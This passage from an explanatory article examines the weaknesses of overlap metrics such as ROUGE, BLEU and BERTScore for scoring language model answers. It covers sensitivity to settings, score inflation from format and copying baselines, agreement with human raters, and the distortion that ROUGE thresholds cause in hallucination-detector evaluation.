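In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) tested how much such choices change ROUGE scores by scoring the same output with different settings. The output was a standard baseline, the first three sentences of each article in a large news dataset, and the references were the human-written highlights. The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100.

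| Change of setting | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Stem the words | +1.68 | +1.31 |
| Remove stopwords | −2.21 | −0.99 |
| Leave out the sentence breaks | none | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +9.92 |

The five leading models on that dataset were about 0.5 points apart on average, so using stemming in one paper but not in another can easily determine which model appears to be ahead.

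Readers usually can't find out how a paper computed its ROUGE scores. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers with ROUGE scores and found that 5% gave the settings and 35% named the software. Of the software citations, 76% were to packages that compute some scores wrongly. In its default form, a popular package from Google Research disagreed with Lin's program on 97% of individual ROUGE-L scores, though its "rougeLsum" option agreed on all of them without stemming. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing the citation passages of scientific papers, reports that swapping one ROUGE package for another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about three points. It attributes the gap to the second package stemming by default.

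These differences mostly make comparisons between papers unreliable. They matter less within a single evaluation, where one script scores every candidate, though they can still favour one candidate over another, as stemming did for the right answer above.

### Why 0.4 means nothing on its own

A correct and complete answer about warfarin scored 0.40 when averaged over two references. "The statement is true" also scored 0.40 against a reference of "True". In Grusky's tests, the first three sentences of a news article, used unchanged as its summary, scored roughly the same on ROUGE-1, at 40 out of 100. Grusky then raised that baseline to 74 by choosing a faulty package and convenient settings, far above the best real model's 48.

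A score is easier to interpret when compared with what a good human answer would get. *References Matter* took three datasets with several human summaries of each document and scored every summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L was between 0.25 and 0.29, so a careful person would score well below 0.4 on these datasets. A model that reached 0.4 would be closer to the references than people are to each other, which is not clear evidence of quality.

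On one news dataset, the best and worst human summaries of the same article differed by an average of about 35 ROUGE-1 points, although all of them were supposed to be good. The researchers also ranked the summarization systems 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen reference per document. The ROUGE and BLEU rankings agreed only weakly to moderately from one draw to the next, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated, so with one reference per document, a system's rank can depend partly on which references are chosen.

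An overlap score should be reported with a comparison, either another candidate scored with the same references and settings or a simple baseline such as an answer to a different instruction. From the radiator answer's 0.21, a reader could at least tell that 0.18 is near the floor for this reference.

### What BERTScore changes

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed as a replacement for exact matching, compares meanings word by word. A language model such as BERT first turns every word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on the sentence around it. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For recall, the metric finds the most similar word in the answer for each word in the reference, and averages these similarities over the reference:

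recall = (1/r) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th word of the reference, yⱼ is the vector of the j-th word of the answer, and r is the number of words in the reference. Precision is the same calculation over the words of the answer, and F1 combines the two as before. In practice the raw scores fall in a narrow range, so an optional step uses the average score b of random sentence pairs to rescale each score to (old − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50.

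Matching words by similarity helps with paraphrase. With the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", and BERTScore is designed to reverse that ranking. "Bleeds" gets credit for its similarity to "bleeding", and "drugs" for its similarity to "ibuprofen". Numbers written as words also score better. According to *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), BERTScore is quite robust to changing figures such as "5" into "five".

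Negation remains a problem, because the score is still an average in which a decisive word counts no more than its neighbours. Suppose the eight unchanged words in the wrong warfarin answer each have a similarity of about 1. Even if the vectors for "no" and "yes", and for "raises" and "lowers", had a similarity of 0, the average would be 0.80. Their similarity is probably much higher, since opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. If it were 0.7 for both pairs, the wrong answer would get 0.94, and the paraphrase would have to score higher than that to beat it. Zhang and colleagues offer a version that gives rare words more weight. That should help with "warfarin", but it may well make the negation problem worse, because "no" and "not" are common words.

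The experiments mostly support this. *Perturbation CheckLists* found that BERTScore and similar metrics were not robust to added negations, antonyms, changed names or changed numbers in translations. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that BERTScore didn't penalize altered numbers, dates and pronouns, and in its printed examples the score rose by 0.17% to 0.52%. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), translations with one critical error of sentiment had an average BERTScore of 0.85. That can be a modest score before rescaling, but nonsense translations scored far lower, so the metric penalized reversed meanings fairly lightly.

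BERTScore is partly sensitive to swapped names. A word's vector depends on its sentence, so the vector for "hospital" differs a little depending on whether the hospital is suing or being sued. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, and found it more robust than the other metrics.

Training a metric on the kinds of errors it misses can make it more sensitive to them. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, retrained a small version of BLEURT, a metric that predicts human ratings, on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentences. They measured how strongly different errors affected its score. A negation had an effect of 0.93, more than half that of a completely unrelated translation (1.64). In the standard BLEURT-20,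 the two figures were 0.15 and 0.81. A changed number still had an effect of only 0.09 in the retrained version.

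## High scores without understanding the task

Overlap metrics credit every word an answer shares with the reference, whatever led the model to write it. A model can therefore raise its score by learning what answers to a type of task usually look like, without using the specific request in the instruction.

### Points that don't depend on the instruction

Scores are easiest to raise on classification tasks because their *output space*, the set of forms or labels an answer may take, is small. Suppose every reference for a task is either "True" or "False". A model that replies in full sentences scores low even when it is right, as GPT-4 did against one-word references. Once the model learns to answer with one of those two words, it averages about 0.5 even by guessing.

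On tasks that rewrite a text, a model can score well by copying its input. If the task is to correct "She go to school every day", returning the sentence unchanged matches five of the six words in the reference and scores 0.83. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested a baseline that picks a random label on classification tasks and copies the input on all others. It scored 38.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-L over 119 test tasks from Natural Instructions v2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks with written definitions and worked examples. T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 32.3, and InstructGPT, with 175 billion, scored 52.1.

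Stock phrases also raise scores. "Thank you so much for inviting us to your wedding" can open an acceptance or a refusal. If the reference is that sentence followed by "We would love to come", the first sentence alone has a ROUGE-L of 0.80. Models learn such openings easily. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 models with LoRA, which adjusts far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning. The tuned models differed from the originals mainly in the first few words of each sentence, and training on 326 times as much data did not significantly improve quality. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the wording throughout, and copying the style of the training answers often made responses less accurate. A model's answers could therefore become more like the references while containing more factual errors.

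*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tests several shortcuts on ELI5, a set of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question has about 12 human-written references, and an answer is scored against the one it matches best. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the validation questions. RAG and BART + DPR are published systems that look up Wikipedia passages before they answer.

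| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| The researchers' own system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than both published systems. On a separate test set, its score dropped to 16.9, just behind BART + DPR at 17.4 but ahead of RAG at 14.1. The researchers' own system outscored the human answers, yet raters preferred the longest human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's answer in 14%. The human score may be somewhat low because Reddit users can read earlier answers and avoid repeating them, but that wouldn't explain why raters disagreed so strongly with the metric.

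Length explains part of the system's lead. Its answers averaged 187 tokens, and when Krishna and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each, ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that tenth to restore the original length raised the score only to 18.2. So longer answers seem to score better mainly because they include more of the words typical of such answers. Most of that benefit comes from the first half, since deleting the second half of every answer lowered the score by just one point.

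The system, which topped the public leaderboard, also made almost no use of the Wikipedia passages in its prompt, which it was supposed to base its answers on. Replacing them with random passages lowered ROUGE-L only from 24.4 to 24.2, and raters had little preference between the two sets of answers. One likely reason is that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data.

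### What tuning taught a small model

Kung and Peng asked how much of the benefit of instruction tuning comes from learning surface patterns. They tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on 756 tasks from Natural Instructions v2 and tested it on 119 tasks it had not seen. Each prompt normally contained a task definition, one or two worked examples and the input.

In one experiment, some copies of the model were trained and tested with the original task definitions, some with simplified ones and some with none. The simplified definitions, described earlier, were blank for writing tasks and listed only the labels for classification tasks. In one task, for instance, the model has to pick which of two sentences makes a story implausible, and the simplified definition was "Label: 1. Label: 2." Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked examples in training with wrong ones,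 whose answers had the right form but didn't fit the input.

Tuning raised ROUGE-L from 22 to 46, and the model could make this gain with simplified definitions or with wrong examples. Kung and Peng conclude that the improvement can come from superficial patterns such as the output format. The experiments support this only in part, because neither removed all the useful information. The prompt with a blank definition still contained two correct examples, from which a model can often work out the task, and the definition was intact when the training examples were wrong. The results do show that the model didn't need the meaning of the definitions to reach its score.

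Training on wrong examples did almost no harm with up to 50 items per task. With 200, the model trained on correct examples scored slightly higher. Wrong examples at test time lowered the scores of every copy, so the tuned models did use the examples they were given. The drop was especially large on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle".

The classification results are stronger evidence that the model learned the answer format. Before tuning, 27% of its answers were permitted labels, and 12.8% were exactly right. After tuning on one training item per task, 97% were permitted labels and 43% were right. Picking a permitted label at random got 42.6% right, because most of these tasks have only two or three labels.

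Dividing the share of answers that were right by the share that used a permitted label gives a rough accuracy among valid answers of about 47% before tuning and 44% after. Tuning on one item per task made far more answers valid but did not make the valid ones more likely to be right, so the 30-point rise is not evidence of understanding. With 200 items per task, exact match reached 52%, about nine points above guessing, so more training did teach the model something besides the format.

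Answer format can even reverse the ranking of two models. On classification, T0 got 34.0% exactly right, less than random guessing, because only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. T5-Large, tuned on ten items per task, got 44.3%. Kung and Peng then restricted both models to the permitted labels. T0 rose to 51.3% and the tuned T5 to 47.1%, so T0 was better at choosing the right label but worse at stating it in the expected form. T0's overall ROUGE-L rose from 32.3 to 40.7 with no change to the model, passing the guess-and-copy baseline's 38.6.

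In one case, the wording of the task definition gave a model points it had not earned. The task was to decide what a number in a text refers to, with labels such as "YEAR", "AGE" and "REFERENCE". For 94% of the test items, the right answer was "REFERENCE" followed by some words from the text. Neither the model trained with the full definition nor the one trained with a simplified definition got any of these items exactly right. But the full definition repeats the word "reference" eight times, and the model trained with it gave that label in 55% of its answers, while the other model did so in 4%. This raised the first model's ROUGE-L by 33.8 points.

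### Alpaca did use the definitions

The earlier result for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, suggests the opposite. Kung and Peng simplified its task definitions only at test time, and its ROUGE-L on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so a substantial part of its score depended on the definitions. Some of the fall may be because a prompt without a definition was unfamiliar to Alpaca. On classification tasks, where the prompts kept the labels, exact match fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%.

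The T5 experiment changed the definitions in training to test whether a model needs them to reach a good score. The Alpaca experiment changed them at test time to test whether an already trained model relies on them, so both results can be true. When Kung and Peng trained Alpaca further on Natural Instructions with simplified definitions, it scored 45.7 on writing tasks with no definition, slightly more than the 44.4 it had reached earlier with full definitions.

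LLaMA, the base model for Alpaca, scored 14.3 on writing tasks before tuning, 45.8 after tuning without definitions and 48.8 after tuning with them. So it made about nine-tenths of the gain without the definition, using only the single worked example, the input and whatever it had learned from the training tasks.

Yin and colleagues found that task definitions mattered more for larger models. They retrained three models on Natural Instructions with full definitions, with each definition's words shuffled, and with no definitions, always keeping two worked examples in the prompt. The guess-and-copy baseline scored 39.2 on the same tasks. The table gives the models' ROUGE-L scores.

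| Model | No definition | Shuffled | Full definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large (400 million parameters) | 38.6 | 39.7 | 40.2 |
| T5-Large (770 million) | 43.6 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| T5-XL (3 billion) | 44.3 | 48.6 | 53.6 |

With all its inputs, BART-Large beat the baseline by only one point. The definition raised BART-Large's score by 1.5 points, T5-Large's by 4 and T5-XL's by 9. Shuffling the definition's words left the two T5 models with a little under half of that gain, so they used word order as well as keywords.

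Even T5-XL scored 53.2, almost as much as with the full definition, when given a short form with only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels. But without the sentences that explain what each label means, its score on classification fell from 70.8 to 61.3. The same change lowered T5-Large's score by less than three points. Kung and Peng mainly studied that size, so their finding that a bare list of labels is enough may be true mostly of very small models.

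### Altered instructions for newer models

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) have since repeated this kind of test on a model closer to those in use. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions with all their words in random order. This model scored 58.0% on school mathematics problems and 62.3% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. A copy tuned on normal instructions scored 56.0% and 60.9%, and these differences are small enough to be chance.

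This is only limited evidence that Kung and Peng's result holds in a model ten times the size. Shuffling "Summarize the following paragraph" leaves the word "summarize" in the prompt. The untuned model also scored 55.8% and 65.8% on the same tests, so they hardly measure what instruction tuning adds. Garbling the instructions at test time did lower scores. A Llama 70B model tuned on clean data fell from 81.8% to 70.1% on the reasoning tasks when Alajrami and colleagues deleted, replaced, misspelled or otherwise disturbed words in every test instruction.

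An instruction matters less when the input already makes the task clear. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, removed the instruction from multiple-choice questions, leaving only the question, the numbered options and the word "Answer:". Across 17 instruction-tuned models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points. A question followed by four options makes the task obvious. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) used tasks that the input doesn't reveal. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 89% right with the best instruction for each task and 8% with no instruction or examples. A test made of questions like those in the first study is therefore a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions.

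Lim and Lim also found that newer models still lose points because of format. They labelled the same options with numbers, letters or Roman numerals and told the models which kind of label to give. Only an exact match with the right label counted. Average accuracy over 20 models was 63% with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 81%, 47% and 8%. Changing the labels doesn't change what the model knows about the subject, and 8% is far below the 25% that guessing would get. Format can therefore make a model look less able than it is, as well as more able. The models ran in a compressed form to save memory, which may have made them less reliable.

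A more direct test is to reverse the instruction and keep the input the same. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked Qwen3.5 models whether short texts were positive or negative in sentiment, then asked for the opposite of the true sentiment. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary instruction for one of their three sentiment datasets. The last column shows how often a model gave the same answer after the instruction changed, counting only texts it had originally classified correctly.

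| Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary instruction | Answer unchanged when it should reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 88% | 96% |
| 2 billion | 90% | 90% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 29% |
| 9 billion | 89% | 20% |
| 27 billion | 90% | 3% |

The smallest and largest models score two points apart on the ordinary instruction. When the instruction is reversed, the largest model almost always changes its answer and the smallest almost never does, a difference the ordinary scores don't show.

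The pattern was similar, with some exceptions, when Farajidizaji and Raina asked for a wrong option on multiple-choice questions or for double the answer to a sum. On one set of sums, for example, the largest model returned the undoubled answer 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Wording mattered a lot for mid-sized models. Across three phrasings of the reversed instruction, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on financial news averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. The reversed task is also harder, since the model has to find the true answer and then change it. A small model might understand "classify the sentiment" and still fail at that extra step. The experiment shows that these models don't adapt to a changed instruction, but it can't prove that they ignore the ordinary one.

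Large models have had trouble with such requests too. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made simple changes to multiple-choice tasks, such as altering the case of the answer or sorting the options. Scores fell by 40% to 50% even for the frontier models of the time. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collected 1,012 instructions that go against common training habits, such as requests for code without comments or for advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, GPT-5 73.7% and Claude 4 Opus 67.2%. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, for example, scored 54.2%, compared with 40.3% for the non-reasoning version.

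Some of these failures probably have little to do with comprehension. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0% when asked for deliberately wrong answers but 72% on code without comments. The 0% score looks more like a trained habit of giving true answers than an inability to understand the request. It still counts as a failure under the behavioural definition of task understanding used here, but it would need a different remedy from a failure of comprehension.

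Reasoning doesn't always help. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made small changes to well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer applied. One puzzle starts with a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, so the number of rabbits stays at two. A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. On altered competition problems whose conditions the models had understood, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 49% and the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 59%. With only 34 problems, that gap could be due to chance. The models in both 2025 studies are more than a year old, and their successors may well do better.

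The 2023 experiments showed that an ordinary score can't distinguish a model that uses the instruction from one that has learned the usual answer. That still applies to larger models, and recent models still gain or lose many points through format alone. But the stronger claim, that tuned models get their scores without using the instruction, doesn't hold for larger models.

### Why the test needs a different score

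An altered instruction is informative only if the model would have behaved differently without it. If a model never uses bullet points when answering a certain question, banning them doesn't show whether it follows the instruction. *ReFormBench* (2026) first collects each model's unrestricted answer to a question, then asks for a format that answer doesn't have.

A team with proxy references could apply the same idea by changing "Write a polite refusal to a wedding invitation" to "Write a polite acceptance", having the reference model answer the new version, and seeing which candidates adapt. ROUGE-L would be a poor way to score the answers. Suppose the new reference is the acceptance from earlier, "Thank you so much for inviting us to your wedding. We would love to come." A candidate that ignores the change might write "Thank you so much for inviting us to your wedding. Sadly, we cannot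 come." and still score 0.83. Farajidizaji and Raina avoided this problem by using labels and numbers that a script can check exactly. Free-text answers need a person or a model to judge whether they accept or decline the invitation. *Inverse IFEval* used judge models, which matched experts' marks 98% of the time after tuning.

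## How far overlap scores agree with human judgement

The warfarin and wedding examples show that overlap scores can be wrong, but not how often. To measure that, researchers compare the scores with human marks on real answers. Agreement depends mostly on how freely a right answer can be worded. On answers of a few words, ROUGE-L scores agree with human marks almost as well as a judge model's do. On longer answers, they usually agree only weakly.

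### Short and long answers

Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared the two cases directly. They chose 20 of the 119 English test tasks in Natural Instructions v2 and drew 15 items from each, for 300 items in total. They tuned three small models (two sizes of Llama 2 and the Nordic model GPT-SW3) on English, Swedish or mixed instructions. The models answered the items in English, in a Swedish translation by GPT-3.5, or in both. Three bilingual raters marked each answer's correctness from 1 to 3, and the majority mark became the standard. The table gives pairwise accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that a method ranks or ties in the same way as the raters.

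| Method | English, short | English, long | Swedish, short | Swedish, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

On short English answers, ROUGE-L's agreement with human judgement came within 0.04 of GPT-4's, and ROUGE-L costs almost nothing to run. When GPT-4 graded without the reference answer, its average agreement over all English tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.62, below ROUGE-L's 0.75.

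Every method did much worse on long answers. The raters' marks tied on about 56% of pairs in the average English task, so a method that called every pair a tie would score about 0.56. The tie rate may differ for long tasks, but none of the long-answer scores is far from 0.56. The methods' scores still contained some information, as shown by Kendall's tau, which gives no credit for ties. Tau was 0.83 on short answers and 0.31 on long ones for ROUGE-L, and 0.92 and 0.48 for GPT-4 with the reference.

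The "long" answers were also fairly short, since the tasks included writing a title, paraphrasing a question and turning two noun phrases into a sentence. An 80-word explanation of how to bleed a radiator can vary far more than a title can, so agreement on such answers could be lower still.

ROUGE-L's overall average of 0.75 therefore depends on the choice of tasks. The averages imply that 13 of the 20 tasks had short answers. If 13 tasks had long answers instead, the same averages for short-answer and long-answer tasks would give an overall average of 0.63. A single figure for how well ROUGE-L matches human judgement is of little use unless the mix of tasks is also known.

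Part of the drop in Swedish came from synonyms. Some models wrote "sannolikt" where the label was "troligt", although both mean "likely". ROUGE-L counts the two words as a mismatch. GPT-4, when given the reference, did equally well on short answers in both languages.

The raters could see the reference answers, which may have raised their agreement with methods that use the same references. The pairs also included answers to different items of a task, so the figures don't directly measure how often ROUGE-L would rank two models correctly.

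### Labels that share words

High agreement on short answers doesn't make the scores themselves meaningful. In one task, a model classifies how two sentences are related as "B entails A", "B contradicts A" or "B neutral A". If the reference is "B entails A" and the model answers "B contradicts A", two of the three words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or about 0.67 (Doostmohammadi and colleagues give it as 0.66). In another task, the labels are "Plausible" and "Not Plausible", and the wrong one also scores about 0.67.

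Suppose a model always gives one of the permitted labels and is right on a share *a* of the items. On the entailment task it averages

*a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 2/3 = 2/3 + *a*/3

A model that is always wrong scores 0.67, and one that guesses among the three labels scores 0.78. On a True/False task, where the labels share no words, the average is simply *a*. Combining the two tasks can put the worse model first:

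| | True/False task | Entailment task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, share right | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Model A, ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Model B, share right | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B, ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Model B is right more often, but Model A scores 0.10 higher on ROUGE-L. The entailment task raises both models' averages, and its scores can only range from 0.67 to 1, so a gain in accuracy there raises ROUGE-L a third as much as the same gain on the True/False task.

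Pairwise accuracy within a task doesn't reveal that wrong labels earn partial credit, because right answers at 1.00 still rank above wrong ones at 0.67. Both tasks are among the 119 that Kung and Peng, and also Yin and colleagues, averaged over, so some of the ROUGE-L points in those studies came from wrong labels. Exact match, which Kung and Peng also reported for classification, gives wrong labels no credit.

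### Turning a score into right or wrong

Some evaluators need to label each answer right or wrong, so they choose a threshold score and count every answer below it as wrong. This is common in research on *hallucination detectors*, methods that try to spot a model's false answers from signs such as low confidence. Testing a detector takes thousands of labelled answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four detector papers from 2024 that labelled answers with ROUGE-L, using thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5.

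With a one-word reference, an answer of *c* words that contains the right word has a ROUGE-L of 2 / (*c* + 1). This falls below 0.3 once the answer has six words, so even an accurate sentence of that length counts as wrong.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured the effect on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models answered questions from three datasets with short references, either with no examples in the prompt or with five that showed the expected brief format. The table gives the percentage of answers counted as right, first by a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and then by a judge model, GPT-4o mini, which saw the references.

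| Dataset and examples | Llama, ROUGE-L | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, none | 24.2 | 7.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
| NQ-Open, five | 28.1 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD, none | 20.2 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| SQuAD, five | 22.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA, none | 58.8 | 29.0 | 71.1 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA, five | 63.7 | 53.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

ROUGE-L scores Llama above Mistral in all six rows, by 6 to 30 points. The judge scores Mistral higher in four of them, though by only 0.3 points in two of those. Answer format probably explains the disagreement. On NQ-Open, giving Mistral five examples of brief answers raised its ROUGE-L accuracy from 7.8% to 20.9%, while its accuracy by the judge fell slightly.

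To find out which method was closer to the truth, Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. They measured how well each method detected wrong answers, so *precision* is the share of answers it flagged as wrong that were wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong answers it flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
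| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.96 |

ROUGE-L and the judge both caught nearly all the wrong answers, but 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged as wrong were right. Janiak and colleagues reverse this in one sentence, where they credit ROUGE with high precision and say that it misses many errors. The figures aren't typical error rates, because they deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Both methods would probably do better on a random sample.

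Changing the threshold can help, but no single value suits every dataset. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) put 450 factual questions to Qwen2.5-7B and told it to answer each in one brief but complete sentence. Four people marked whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. The table gives each method's agreement with the four raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

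| Method | Kappa with human raters |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Judge model (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another human rater | 0.83–0.86 |

At a threshold of 0.5, which several published papers use, ROUGE-L agreed with people no better than chance. The best threshold also differed between question sets. On TriviaQA, kappa was 0.41 to 0.47 at a threshold of 0.1 but below 0.10 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, kappa was only 0.10 to 0.13 at 0.1 but 0.38 to 0.48 at 0.3. A team needs some human labels from its own task to know which threshold to use.

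ROUGE-L recall did much better without tuning. At a threshold of 1.0, it accepts any answer that contains all the reference's words in order, even if there are other words around or between them. That suits short factual references, but a model could exploit it by listing several guesses, such as "1812, 1813 or 1814". The threshold also doesn't work for long references, because an independently written answer will almost never contain every word of an 80-word explanation.

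### When length decides the result

Labelling answers right or wrong by a threshold on the overlap score can also distort comparisons between detectors of wrong answers. Researchers usually evaluate a detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

Janiak and colleagues tested a detector that uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with no examples in the prompt, the detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. This is the largest drop among the published detectors they tested. They report it as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower value. As a share of the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.

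With Llama on TriviaQA, however, the same method's score rose from 0.733 to 0.789. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was fairly stable. Its average score over the three datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

Length explains much of the change. Rating longer answers as more likely to be wrong gave an AUROC of 0.934 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with ROUGE-L labels, better than any of the published detectors, but only 0.634 with the judge's labels. ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, so any detector that responds to length will seem to predict errors. When Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences within the answers, which adds no information, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

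Length carries some information about correctness, since Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. When the prompt contained five examples, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral with the judge's labels. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, average length scored 0.721, and four of the more complex methods beat it, the best with 0.784. The claim that a simple length rule rivals complex detectors therefore holds better for Mistral than for Llama.

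Santilli and colleagues show mathematically why this kind of error is worse than random noise. Let *p* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *q* the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*p* + *q* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With *p* and *q* both at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 measures 0.74 and one with 0.70 measures 0.66, so both scores drop but their order stays the same. If the labelling errors and the detector both depend on length, the formula no longer applies and the order can change. Likewise, when comparing candidate models, random scoring errors mostly average out over 1,000 instructions, but a penalty for long answers affects a model that consistently writes long answers on nearly every instruction.

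### Errors in both directions

The table gives examples from three of these studies in which ROUGE-L scores a good answer too low or a wrong answer too high, and shows whether each answer would pass a threshold of 0.3.

| Reference | Answer | Right? | ROUGE-L | Verdict at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | Yes | 0.15 | Wrong |
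| Relief | Elevation | Yes | 0 | Wrong |
| The hairs are white. | The underside of the leaflets is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs. | Yes | 0.22 | Wrong |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | No | 0.50 | Right |
| B entails A | B contradicts A | No | 0.67 | Right |

The first, second and fourth examples are from Janiak and colleagues, who found that ROUGE-L's most common error was to penalize correct answers for their length. Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. With no examples in the prompt, the judge accepted 39.0% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and ROUGE-L accepted 7.8%, so ROUGE-L rejected an answer that the judge accepted in at least 31% of cases. ROUGE-L can also be too lenient. For Llama on SQuAD with five examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L accepted 22.0% of answers and the judge accepted 18.3%, so ROUGE-L accepted some answers that the judge rejected.

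When outputs share a fixed structure, the main error of overlap scores can be crediting wrong answers. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tests models that turn questions into database queries. It scores 1,917 query results by a variant of BLEU and by how many rows each result shares with the correct one. Wrong rows often contain many of the same words as right ones, so the BLEU score was higher than the row score on 65.9% of the results and lower on 3.1%. BLEU penalized 2.9% of the results for listing exactly the right rows in a different order.

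Some correct answers lose points for true details that the reference leaves out. In the first example above, "1813" is a complete answer and "written by Jane Austen" is a true addition. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria. An answer is *faithful to the reference* if the reference supports everything in it. It is *factually correct* if it doesn't contradict the reference and makes no false specific claims. The answer that mentions Austen is factually correct but not faithful to the reference.

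One study compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore, seven judge models and other automatic methods with human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers. The automatic methods agreed with the human labels substantially less than two people agreed with each other. When methods that in effect tested faithfulness made errors, they mostly flagged correct answers as wrong.

An overlap metric that marks down good paraphrases underrates the candidate, especially if the candidate writes at greater length or in a different style from the references. The metric can also overrate a candidate by crediting wrong answers, which is the more dangerous error if someone will rely on the candidate's answers about drug doses.

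### Single answers and averages

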